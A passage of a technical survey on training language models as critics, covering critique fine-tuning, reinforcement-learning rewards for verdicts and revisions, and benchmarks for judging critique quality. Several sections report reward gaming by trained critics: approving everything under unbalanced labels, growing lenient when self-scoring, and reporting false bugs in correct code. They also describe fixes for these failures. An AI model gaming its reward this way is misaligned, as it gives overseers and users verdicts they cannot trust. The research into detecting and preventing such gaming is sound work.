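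This account does not explain why training on critiques should bring out more ability than training on answers from the same teacher. Critiques might do less damage to the model's existing habits, as the GSM8K scores in the original CFT study suggested. In instruction-tuned models, however, the damage came from training on critiques rather than answers.

**The model learns to find errors.** To test whether the content of a critique matters, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained the Llama model with CGD on about 10,000 problems and changed only the critiques. One version used the real critiques, another used critiques of unrelated problems, and a third used the same sentence for every problem, saying that the answer was incorrect and needed correcting.

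| Critique in the input | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50.6 | 22.5 | 3.3 |
| Relevant critique | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Fixed sentence | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |
| Critique of another problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |

Relevant critiques worked best, so the model was using their content. But the fixed sentence, which explains nothing, still produced about half to two-thirds of the gain over the untrained model. Relevant critiques beat the fixed sentence by 1.5 points on MATH-500 and by two questions on AMC23. All three versions scored about the same on GSM8K.

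This is the most direct evidence that explaining an error helps, but it comes from CGD, where the model receives the critique as input, rather than CFT, where the model has to write it. The relevant critiques may also have helped by supplying the solution, as in the nitride example.

There is only weak evidence that better critics are also better solvers, which we would expect if learning to find errors were the main cause of the gains. The original CFT model was unreliable at judging its own solutions. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's critiques was better at correcting another model's answers than the one trained on its own critiques. The first raised the other model's score from seven AIME problems to 12, and the second raised it to ten. Yet both trained models solved 60.2% of the problems themselves.

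Another result from CGD also suggests that the model does not benefit mainly from studying mistakes. In a test with 25,000 examples, training only on wrong student answers gave the lowest average score, 36.8. Training only on correct answers gave 38.6, and an equal mixture gave 39.9.

### Critiques without the solution

None of these papers tests CFT on critiques with the corrected solution removed. The shorter critiques in the original study don't test this, because Wang, Yue and Chen selected them by length and many may still contain a solution. Telling the teacher to withhold the answer doesn't guarantee a critique without the solution, as the nitride example shows.

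A developer could run the test by splitting each critique of a wrong answer into an explanation of where the error is and why it is wrong, and a corrected solution. The developer would then train three copies of the same model, one to write the explanation, one to write the corrected solution, and one to write both, with the same flawed answers as input and the same total number of training tokens. In the pens example, "74 is wrong because the multiplication dropped the carried 1" would belong to the explanation, and "84 minus 5 is 79" to the corrected solution.

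If training on the explanations alone kept most of the gain, it would be much more plausible that CFT works by teaching models to find errors. If the gain came mostly from the solutions, CFT would mainly be a good way to train on a teacher's answers. The test should include a non-Qwen base model and an instruction-tuned model. Otherwise, the result could again reflect abilities that are easy to bring out in Qwen.

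### Which target to choose

For a base model with strong mathematical pretraining, CFT is a reasonable first choice if the goal is to improve mathematics with limited resources. The public set of GPT-4o critiques works well, and one short training run is enough to see a gain. CGD may do better with the same teacher, but the student must first answer every question, and each question then needs a corrected answer as well as a critique. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues estimate that producing the data takes about 40 processor hours and training takes eight.

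For **an instruction-tuned model that people will use as a general assistant**, corrected answers or the teacher's own answers are safer training targets than critiques. The developer should measure instruction following before and after training, since an average over mathematics tests would not reveal a decline in it. Training on the teacher's answers needs no critiques and is worth trying before more elaborate methods.

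Kapusuzoglu and colleagues suggest a quick check of whether CGD will help a particular model. It measures how much a critique reduces the size of the gradient, the signal used to update the model's parameters, when the model predicts the corrected answer. They tried it on only three models, and Mixtral had twice the Llama model's reduction but gained slightly less from CGD, so a small training run would be a better guide.

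If a model already reasons at length, the training texts should be about as long as the reasoning the developer wants to keep. A developer with an answer key can have the model write and filter its own critiques, though the gains are likely to be a few points at most. Training on critiques and revisions offers larger gains if users can wait for a second attempt and the data also includes direct solutions.

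If a model's job is to review other models' work, critiques are the natural training target, because the model will write them in use. The developer should then choose between datasets by how many real errors the critic finds and how many false ones it reports, rather than by how well it solves problems.

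## Rewarding judgments that can be checked

A model trained to copy critiques also copies their mistakes, so it is unlikely to surpass its teacher. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own critiques, and developers only need a way to score them, such as checking against an answer key or running a program. The model can therefore improve even when there is no better critic to copy.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, compared both approaches on the same data. They trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, which reads both images and text, on about 40,000 questions about images. Each question came with two answers, a label for the better one, and an explanation written by a GPT model. Training the model to copy the explanations raised its average score on two tests of judging answers only from 61.3 to 62.0. Discarding the explanations and rewarding the model for matching the labels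 raised the average to 68.1. Some of the labels also came from GPT models, so the reward still depended partly on those models' judgments.

### Two rewards

As before, x is the question, y the answer and c the critique. The simpler reward compares the critique's verdict with a known label:

verdict reward = 1 if the verdict in c matches the label of y, and 0 otherwise

The other reward depends on what a solver does with the critique. The solver reads x, y and c, then writes a revised answer y′:

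revision reward = 1 if y′ is correct, and 0 otherwise

Both rewards differ from CriticGPT's, which came from a model trained on people's rankings.

Most of the projects described here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The critic writes several critiques of the same answer, and the algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

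If one of four critiques of an answer receives a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, its advantage is about 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.58. Training makes the successful critique more likely and the others less likely. If all four receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that answer.

### How a critic can earn a high reward without judging anything

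Suppose 80% of the training answers are right. A critic that always says "right" earns an average verdict reward of 0.8 without reading them. More generally, if q is the share of answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that the critic approves, and b is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, then:

average verdict reward = qa + (1 − q)b

If 80% of the answers in the training data are right, a critic that calls every answer right gets an average reward of 0.8. A critic that judges 75% of right answers and 75% of wrong answers correctly gets only 0.75, so training can favor the useless critic over the useful one. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the useless critic gets 0.5 and the useful one still gets 0.75. Developers can balance the data by dropping surplus right answers or, in this example, by counting each wrong answer four times.

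This problem occurred in one training run in *Critique to Verify*, where about 75% of the samples were wrong and the model learned to exploit the reward. Using equal numbers of right and wrong samples solved the problem.

Balancing the data once may not be enough, because a solver's answers are often mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore rebalance every batch in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. A critic might also guess whether an answer is right from the question's difficulty, since hard questions get more wrong answers. Including both right and wrong answers to the same question makes that guess less useful.

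The labels also need to come from outside the model. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how, when one model both writes and scores answers, training can raise the reward by making the model more lenient, until it approves almost everything. *CoVerRL* (2026) reports the opposite failure, in which a system trained without an answer key ended up rejecting nearly every answer, right or wrong.

### Rewarding successful revisions of code

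Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, used the revision reward to train a critic for computer programs, a method they call CTRL. The solver and the critic both started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and only the critic changed during training. The training data contained 18,820 programming problems with tests.

The critic's training began with supervised fine-tuning. The model wrote critiques using the test results, including error messages, and then learned to write the same critiques without seeing those results. During reinforcement learning, which came next, the critic received a reward of 1 if the solver's revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise.

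The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, after one critique and one revision. All figures are percentages of the whole set.

| Critic | Solved | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| CTRL after supervised fine-tuning | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
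| CTRL after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the critic helped the solver repair more wrong programs but also led it to break more correct ones. Only 7.88% of the programs were correct at first, and the solver broke 3.03% of all programs, or 38% of the correct ones. Reinforcement learning cut that share to 11%. Almost two-thirds of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from breaking fewer correct programs, and the rest came from repairing more wrong ones.

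The untrained model also reached 11.76% when it could see the test results while writing its critiques, whereas the trained critic did so without running anything.

Repeating the process helped too. After five rounds, the solver got 16.24% of the problems right with the trained critic, compared with 12.48% with GPT-4o as the critic and 9.21% with the untrained model. The critic also helped a stronger solver, raising GPT-4o's score from 20.61% to 25.45% over five rounds.

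The benefit was less consistent on other tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent programming problems, GPT-4o scored 33.39% after one critique from the trained critic and 35.36% after one from the untrained model. The trained critic raised Qwen2.5-Coder's LiveCodeBench score, but 16.61% of the revised programs exceeded the time limit, up from 10.54% of the originals.

### Rewarding revisions that a judge prefers

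Summaries and conversations have no tests to run. For such tasks, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, had a model judge whether the revision was better than the original. Their method is called Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), and its reward is critique utility:

utility of c = the probability that a revision written with c beats the original answer

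To estimate a critique's utility, the solver uses it to write five revisions. Qwen2.5-72B compares each revision with the original twice, swapping the order the second time. A win for the revision counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the utility is the average of the ten results.

The team computed the utilities of four critiques per answer in advance, then trained the critic toward new probabilities:

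new probability = old probability × exp(utility / β) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(utility / β) over the four critiques, and β controls how far the probabilities move. If β is 1 and the utilities are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the target multiplies the critiques' probabilities by about 1.42, 1.16, 0.78 and 0.64. The critic therefore learns how much better one critique is than another.

As a baseline, the team had the same judge pick the better of two critiques directly and trained critics on those preferences. The table shows results for critics based on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over five solvers. The utility scores come from GPT-4's judgments, and the MATH and GSM8K scores are percentages of answers that match the answer key.

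| Source of the revision | Utility × 100 | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, not revised | – | 17.1 | 42.1 |
| Revised without a critique | 72.6 | 22.9 | 54.4 |
| Untrained critic | 75.8 | 25.4 | 58.1 |
| Critic trained on preferred critiques | 72.9 | 21.9 | 60.8 |
| Critic trained on utility | 84.3 | 32.3 | 71.0 |

Revised answers usually beat the originals even without a critique, which partly explains the high utility scores. The trained critic's score of 84.3 is about 12 points higher than the score with no critic. The mathematics scores are stronger evidence because they are based on an answer key, so a revision that merely looks better to a judge would not raise them.

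People also compared the two critics' critiques of 200 answers. They preferred the utility-trained critic's in 38.0% of cases and the preference-trained critic's in 29.5%, with ties in the rest. The difference was larger for the resulting revisions, at 47.5% to 27.0%. Yu and colleagues found that the preference-trained critic often analyzed the answer more thoroughly but gave the solver vaguer suggestions about what to change.

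### Why successful revisions do not guarantee good verdicts

The revision reward does not directly measure whether the critic's verdict is right. In CTRL, supervised fine-tuning raised the F1 score for verdicts, averaged over right and wrong programs, from 61.19% to 68.55%. Reinforcement learning then raised it only to 69.10%.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. When they used the revision reward, the critic became too cautious. The solver changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but fixed hardly any more wrong ones. When they instead gave a reward of 1 for fixing a wrong answer and 0.2 for keeping a right one, the solver fixed more wrong answers, but the critic objected too readily to right ones.

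A simple calculation shows how both biases can arise. Suppose the solver always keeps an answer the critic approves. When the critic objects, the solver keeps a right answer half the time and fixes a wrong one 20% of the time.

| Reward | Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward for approving | Expected reward for objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision reward | 40% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 1 for fixing, 0.2 for keeping | 60% | 0.12 | 0.14 |

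With the revision reward, the critic does better by approving an answer it has reason to believe is wrong, because the solver is unlikely to fix the answer and might make it wrong if it is right. With the other reward, the critic does better by objecting to an answer it has reason to believe is right.

Xi and colleagues also tried subtracting the original answer's score from the revision reward, but the critic was just as cautious. The critic can't change that score, so the subtraction lowers the reward for approving and objecting by the same amount.

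To solve this, they train the critic in two stages. The first uses only the verdict reward. The second uses the revision reward plus 0.2 times the verdict reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic. The table gives results for 7-billion-parameter models, including a version of CTRL that the team trained for comparison.

| Critic | MATH, after revision | MATH, verdicts | GSM8K, after revision | GSM8K, verdicts |
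|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | – | 75.7 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.8 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| CTRL | 53.9 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 90.4 |

The method needs no stronger teacher, since the initial critiques came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its lead was smaller on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it beat CTRL by only 0.8 points.

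Further tests with the 3-billion-parameter model show that both rewards matter. After the first stage alone, the critic's verdicts on MATH were 78.7% accurate, compared with 69.3% for CTRL, but the solver's revised answers were slightly less accurate (45.9% versus 46.1%). A critic can therefore detect that an answer is wrong without helping to fix it. The full method reached 48.6%. Skipping the first stage but keeping both rewards in the second gave 47.6%, so much of the benefit comes from combining the rewards rather than from the order of the stages. *RefCritic* (2025) also combines the two kinds of reward.

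### Teaching the solver when to resist criticism

A solver can also replace a right answer with a wrong one because it accepts criticism too readily. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the solver instead of the critic. The solver answers a science question, then receives feedback that challenges the answer, prompts the solver to check it or expresses support for it. The feedback contains no hint about the right answer, and its tone is unrelated to whether the solver was right.

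Trained with an ordinary reward for a correct final answer, Qwen3.5-9B changed 3.89% of its answers from wrong to right after feedback and 3.72% from right to wrong, so feedback barely improved its accuracy.

ReCrit gives a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. With this reward, the solver corrected 7.27% of the answers and changed 2.17% from right to wrong.

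The complete system, which includes another trained model that chooses the final answer, reached 55.6% accuracy after feedback, compared with 45.4% for the untrained model. Without the model that chooses the final answer, accuracy was 53.0%, and the solver changed only 1.68% of the answers from right to wrong, instead of 4.58%.

### Training a solver to judge

Critique fine-tuning improves a solver by training it to copy critiques. Researchers have also tried rewarding a solver for correct verdicts, without giving it critiques to copy.

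Chen and colleagues compared two ways of training three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. One version of each model learned to solve problems, earning a reward for correct answers. The other learned only to judge whether its own answers were correct, using equal numbers of right and wrong ones. Both trained for 1,000 steps. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests and the average length of a solution in tokens.

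| Model size | Trained to solve: accuracy | Length | Trained to judge: accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 1,604 | 21.7 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 3,273 | 29.5 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 4,458 | 38.4 | 1,152 |

The models trained to judge solved about as many problems as the others and wrote much less. They also became better at judging another model's solutions. The smallest model's judging accuracy rose from 45.6% to 62.3%, but only to 46.0% when it was trained to solve problems instead.

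This comparison shows that learning to judge can match learning to solve, but not how much either one helps, because the main results leave out the untrained models. A separate test of the smallest model, scored on its most common answer from repeated attempts, gives some idea. Its average across four of the test sets was 23.1% before training, 23.4% after training to solve and 25.1% after training to judge. So the smallest model trained to judge may have matched a version that had improved very little from training to solve.

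Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter solutions to better checking, with fewer pointless reviews of correct steps. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge recovered from these mistakes more often than the one trained to solve. The models may also have got used to writing less, if judging an answer takes fewer words than solving a problem.

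Alternating between the two kinds of training worked better than training only to solve problems, and raised the averages to 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%. Using both rewards in the same training step was less reliable and lowered the largest model's average to 37.2%.

*Critique-Coder* combines verdict rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning for programming. The researchers turned 20% of their 23,069 programming questions into judging tasks, in which the model read a program written by another model and received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. On the remaining questions, it wrote a program and received a reward equal to the share of tests the program passed.

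The programs to be judged came from a model that was worse at these problems than the one being trained, so this was not distillation from a stronger teacher. Slow tests could make a correct program look wrong, so the team labeled a program correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. Some programs with bugs must have been labeled correct as a result.

| Share of judging tasks | Average on five programming scores, Qwen3-4B |
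|---|---|
| Untrained model | 44.8 |
| 0% | 45.7 |
| 20% | 47.2 |
| 50% | 46.2 |
| 100% | 44.5 |

The 20% mixture also helped Qwen3-8B, which averaged 51.5, up from 49.8 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The team used LiveCodeBench both to choose the best version of each model and as one of the five scores in the average. With LiveCodeBench excluded, the mixture still leads by 1.2 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger one.

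Training only on judging tasks worked well in mathematics but left Qwen3-4B slightly worse at programming than before. One likely reason is that judging an answer to a mathematics problem often requires solving the problem, while a model can find a bug without writing a complete program. The studies also used different models, and *Critique-Coder*'s judging tasks did not use the model's own answers.

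The images study is a third case in which training a model to judge answers made it better at solving problems. Rewarding Qwen-2.5-VL-7B for choosing the better answer raised its average on nine tests of reasoning about images from 42.1 to 45.8. Wang and colleagues also trained a version rewarded only for reasoning before answering and using the required format. It reached 43.9, so about half of the gain did not depend on rewarding correct judgments. On seven more general tests about images, however, the format reward alone lowered the average from 58.6 to 57.4, while the full reward raised it to 60.7.

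The projects got different results when they used the trained model to pick its own best answer. *Critique-Coder* wrote ten programs per problem and judged each one 64 times, but choosing the program with the most approvals brought no improvement. The images model compared 128 of its own answers in pairs until one remained. This raised its average on five tests from 54.9 to 64.0, while choosing the most common answer gave 58.3. Comparing two answers may be easier than judging one alone, but the projects' tasks differ too much to be sure.

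### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Even with balanced labels, a critique with a correct verdict but a false explanation can earn a verdict reward, just as it can pass a verdict filter. GRPO gives every token in a rewarded critique, including those in false claims, the same positive advantage. Training can therefore make the model more likely to repeat a hallucinated problem. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites research in which models trained to debug programs, with test results as the only reward, learned to report bugs in correct code.

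In an example from *Judging the Justification* (2026), two critiques would both earn the full verdict reward because they correctly rank answer A above answer B. One points out B's unit conversion error. The other treats B's false result of "about 5 minutes" as correct and ranks A higher mainly for its presentation.

*R-Align* (2026) gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is correct and a second model accepts the reasons. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward for judging proofs is similar. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compared a verdict reward with one that multiplies the scores for the verdict and the reasons, keeping the rest of the training the same, and found that the combined reward produced better judges.

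Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the model began giving verdicts that contradicted its own explanations. The verdict reward is still needed to keep the two consistent. But another model usually has to check the reasons, so that part of the reward again depends on how good that model's judgment is.

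## Measuring whether a critic is any good

Suppose a critic reads the pens answer, which gives seven times 12 as 74, and writes, "Incorrect. The subtraction in the second step is wrong." A test that scores only verdicts would give the critic full marks, because the answer is incorrect. But the subtraction is right, and the mistake is in the multiplication. A solver that followed this critique would recheck 74 minus 5, get 69 again and keep the mistake.

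A full test of a critic has to answer four questions:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Is the verdict right? | Share of wrong answers rejected and share of right answers accepted |
| Does the critique locate the real error? | Share of wrong answers in which the critic names the first wrong step |
| Are the reported problems real? | Precision: real problems divided by all reported problems |
| Does the critique help its reader? | The reader's success with the critique minus their success without it |

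Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, had people rate critiques from an earlier test that scored only the verdicts. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but the raters judged almost a third of those low-quality. They also approved of most critiques with a wrong verdict. Overall, the verdict score and the human rating disagreed on about four in ten critiques.

RealCritic instead has the model critique a solution and then correct it, and scores the correction. Half of the supplied solutions are right, so a model that changed nothing would score 50%. GPT-4o averaged 55.1% over eight sets of questions. On one set, MMLU-STEM, it scored 37.0%, compared with 59.9% when it answered the same questions directly. These models are now old, but here too critiques turned some right answers into wrong ones. The team adjusted its prompt and added a check to discourage models from solving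 the problem afresh instead of correcting the supplied solution.

### Why precision falls when errors are rare

A critic's precision depends partly on how many of the answers it reads are bad. Take a critic that flags 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If half of 1,000 answers are bad:

- It correctly flags 80% of 500 bad answers, which is 400.
- It wrongly flags 10% of 500 good answers, which is 50.
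- Its precision is 400 / 450, or 89%.

If only one answer in twenty is bad:

- It correctly flags 80% of 50 bad answers, which is 40.
- It wrongly flags 10% of 950 good answers, which is 95.
- Its precision is 40 / 135, or 30%.

In general, if b is the share of answers that are bad, r the share of bad answers flagged and f the share of good answers flagged:

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

The critic is the same in both cases, but seven in ten of its flags are false when errors are rare. Other common scores do not show this change. The table includes three different scores that researchers call F1.

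| Score | Half the answers bad | One in twenty bad |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 89% | 30% |
| Accuracy of verdicts | 85% | 90% |
| F1 for detecting bad answers | 84% | 43% |
| F1 for detecting good answers | 86% | 94% |
| F1 as ProcessBench defines it | 85% | 85% |

Accuracy rises even though a critic that approved everything would now get 95%. ProcessBench's F1 is the measure from the DeepCritic tests. It stays the same because it combines separate accuracies for flawed and correct solutions, and neither depends on the mix of answers. (The table assumes that the critic locates every error it detects.)

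Developers who plant errors in test solutions decide how many solutions contain one, and often choose half. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), for example, tests critics on 225 sound medical solutions and 225 corrupted ones. Such a test can measure how often a critic catches errors and how often it flags correct solutions, but its precision figure applies only when half the solutions contain errors. The developer has to recalculate precision for the error rate expected in use.

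To keep 89% precision when one answer in twenty is bad, this critic could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of good answers. A small test can't confirm a rate that low. Even if a critic flagged none of 95 good answers, its true false-flag rate could be about 3%, giving a precision of 58%. Tests therefore need many more good answers than bad ones. The critic may also catch fewer than 80% of bad answers in practice, since critics often miss more natural errors than planted ones. If it caught only 40% of natural errors and still flagged 10% of good answers, its precision would be 17%.

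### FindTheFlaws

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, tested verdicts and explanations separately, using errors that experts had identified. Recchia and colleagues' longer version (2025) explains how they built the five datasets:

- **Modified TheoremQA:** GPT-4 planted errors in expert solutions to mathematics, science and finance problems. The researchers revised the results by hand and kept 95 questions.
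- **GPQA Diamond Plus:** GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions to very difficult science questions. Experts, most of whom had PhDs, rewrote or edited the majority to make the errors subtler.
- **Adversarial MedQA:** These are natural errors. The team selected medical exam questions so that GPT-4 had answered 80% of them wrong, and two clinicians assessed each answer. The tests leave out 97 of the 319 questions because neither clinician had agreed with the answer key.
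- **Python650:** GPT-4 planted bugs in working programs, and the team kept bugs that made a program fail its tests and that GPT-4 then overlooked. The dataset also contains arguments for and against each program, with experts' notes on what is wrong with the arguments.
- **CELS:** Experts marked each sentence of model-written arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

The team tested eight models, the newest from May 2025. Each model had to decide whether a solution was correct and, if not, describe the error. A Claude model then judged whether that description matched the expert's. The table shows the best score on each task. Verdict scores are F1 scores for detecting good answers.

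| Dataset | Verdict | Error identified | Comparison for error identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 93.7 | 80.4 | 34.4 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 79.9 | 69.1 | 78.5 |
| Modified TheoremQA | 87.2 | 87.4 | 90.5 |
| Python650, judging arguments | 97.0 | 76.8 | 59.6 |
| Python650, right verdict but faulty reasons | – | 40.1 | 26.4 |
| CELS, surgery | 93.6 | 81.9 | 84.6 |
| CELS, Lojban | 90.3 | 86.6 | 86.7 |

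The comparison figures come from human experts, except on GPQA and TheoremQA, where they come from OpenAI's o3. The model was given the correct solution alongside the flawed one, but its description of the first error still matched the expert's just 78.5% of the time on GPQA and 90.5% on TheoremQA. Scores near those figures may therefore be about as high as this kind of grading allows.

Critics with good verdict scores did not always give good explanations. On GPQA, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it identified the actual error less often.

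Human scores on Adversarial MedQA may be low partly because the clinicians read GPT-4's argument before judging and were persuaded by it. One clinician agreed with GPT-4 on 69.1% of the first 149 questions. After the team warned the clinicians that GPT-4 did badly on these questions, that clinician's agreement with GPT-4 fell to 57.6%, and agreement with the answer key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The warning made no significant difference to the other clinicians.

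The hardest task used arguments that correctly called a program right or wrong but gave faulty reasons. The best model identified the fault in only 40.1% of them. Experts also often disagreed with one another on this task, so some of the models' failures may be differences of opinion.

### How 2026 models score

Published ProcessBench results are mostly for older models. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) includes no frontier model from 2026 in its results table. It lists o1-mini, from 2024, at 87.9, well ahead of its own specialized critic at 75.8. The table also shows how lenient a critic can be. On olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 97.3% of correct solutions but found the first error in only 19.5% of flawed ones, for an F1 of 32.5.

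Newer models have done less well on other material. In *CatchBench* (2026), models must find the decisive mistake in an agent's failed attempt at a task. GPT-5.5 scored highest of eleven models, at 0.452 out of 1, although the test shortened long steps, which may have removed useful evidence. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), which covers medical reasoning, GPT-5.4 led the general-purpose models with 75.4%. A specialized critic detected 83.8% of wrong steps but also flagged many correct ones, so its overall score was only 56.1%.

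The most recent results come from code review. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested models as reviewers on 1,000 open-source code changes, each containing a bug that people had found before or after accepting the change. The models could search the whole codebase and run programs. Claude Opus 5 included the known bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about five months older.

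But Opus 5 reported about six problems per change, while Opus 4.6 reported just over two. When only each model's top finding counted, Opus 5 scored about 42% and Opus 4.6 about 36%. Much of the improvement therefore came from reporting more problems, and the benchmark does not measure how many of them were false. Reviewers also did worse on a large company's private code, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines.

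*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that the best reviewers caught only about a third of known bugs. Those reviewers used older models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and saw only the proposed change, which probably explains much of the difference. The study also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer. Judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

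### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI's December 2025 report on its code reviewer relies partly on developers' reactions to the reviewer's comments, and those reactions have the same weakness. Trębacz and colleagues trained the reviewer specifically for code review as part of OpenAI's Codex models. GPT-5 caught more critical bugs with fewer false alarms when it could see the whole codebase and run programs, and the training for code review improved it further. OpenAI uses the reviewer on every proposed change to its internal code.

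The team chose precision over recall because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. The reviewer should comment only when the expected value is positive:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The average comment then saves about 41 minutes at 89% precision but loses 6 at 30%. A correct comment about a typo can also lose time if checking it takes longer than fixing the typo saves.

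When a critic scores a model's code during training, no developer has to read its false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want it to flag more possible errors than a critic whose comments go to developers.

More than 80% of developers' reactions to the deployed reviewer's comments were positive. This suggests that developers like many of the comments, but it is weak evidence about recall, because they cannot react to comments the reviewer failed to make. The team does not report what share of comments received a reaction, and developers who reacted may differ from those who did not.

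A positive reaction also doesn't prove a comment is correct. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said even experienced engineers hired to evaluate the comments found it hard to judge them when the code was not their own. She had also dismissed comments on her own code, then found after an hour's work that the reviewer was right.

Developers changed their code after 52.7% of comments, which is better evidence than a reaction because changing code takes more effort. But some changes may have been unnecessary. The team also reports that fewer accepted changes needed bug fixes later. That would be the most relevant evidence, but they give no figures.

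Testing a reviewer on past failures gives more direct evidence about missed bugs. OpenAI describes a test by the software company Datadog, which ran Codex on code changes that had contributed to past incidents. Human reviewers had missed the risks in all these changes. Engineers said Codex's feedback would have made a difference in more than ten cases, about 22% of those examined. However, the engineers already knew what had gone wrong, and a test of only past failures can't show how often the reviewer raises false alarms on sound code.

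OpenAI still offered the reviewer in late 2026. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* describes it alongside a separate security review and explains how developers can write their own review rules.

### Model judges and human checks

Most of these benchmarks use another model to grade the critiques. This works fairly well when the judge only has to compare a comment with a known bug. Yang, He and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between their judges and people on 40 reviews, and *SWR-Bench*, another code review benchmark, reports about 90% agreement.

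It is harder to decide whether any other complaint is valid. One of the judges used by Pereira and colleagues agreed with the majority of three developers on 71.7% of 60 comments. With so few comments, the true rate could be from about 59% to 82%. Judges also differ in strictness. All nine reviewers got their highest usefulness scores from GPT-5.4 and their lowest from DeepSeek V4 Flash, so scores from different judges are not comparable.

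A model judge can reward longer critiques in two ways. If a critique gets credit when any of its comments mentions the known bug, adding comments can raise its score but never lower it. Limiting every critic to the same number of comments reduces this advantage. A lenient judge can also reward padding. Pereira and colleagues told their judge to reject a comment as noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful, so a reviewer could raise its usefulness score by adding safe, minor suggestions.

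Confident wording can mislead a judge that can't check a claim. "This crashes when the list is empty" and "This might crash if the list can be empty" may describe the same possible bug. If the judge can't run the program or see whether the list is ever empty, it may prefer the first comment only because it sounds more certain.

People can correct the judge's score by checking a sample of comments, which has to include some that the judge rejected. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of comments, and people find that 70% of the accepted comments in the sample and 20% of the rejected ones are valid. The estimated share of valid comments is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 60%. People should also examine some answers in which the critic found nothing, or the check will not reveal missed errors.

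Human checks can also find mistakes in the answer key that would cause a critic's correct verdict to be marked wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), specialists reviewed 56 problems from a physics benchmark and found errors in 21. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.29% on the full original benchmark and 87.50% on the corrected set, though the two tests covered different selections of problems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted review of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, flagged fatal errors in about a third of its problems. After a human review found errors of some kind in 42%, Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

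## When a critic learns from another model's judgments

Specialists could correct the faulty physics and mathematics benchmarks by going back to the problems, but in many critique datasets the only answer key is another model's judgment. For example, GPT-5 was both CriticGen's teacher and the main judge of its results.

If the same model supplies the labels, filters the critiques and grades the test, none of the developer's scores will reveal the kinds of error it misses or the problems it hallucinates. When the model misses a kind of error, its critiques never mention it, those critiques pass the filter, and the critic gets full marks for approving the flawed answer. The critic also gets credit for reporting a problem that the model hallucinates.

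### A thousand flawed answers

Suppose a teacher model catches the errors in 800 of 1,000 flawed answers, and a student model learns to copy its verdicts exactly. The student's accuracy is 100% when measured against the teacher's verdicts, but its true recall is 80%.

The developer could add a second checker and treat an answer as flawed if either model flags it. If the second checker catches half of the 200 flawed answers that the teacher missed, recall rises to 90%. If it tends to miss the same answers as the teacher and catches only a tenth of the 200, recall rises to 82%.

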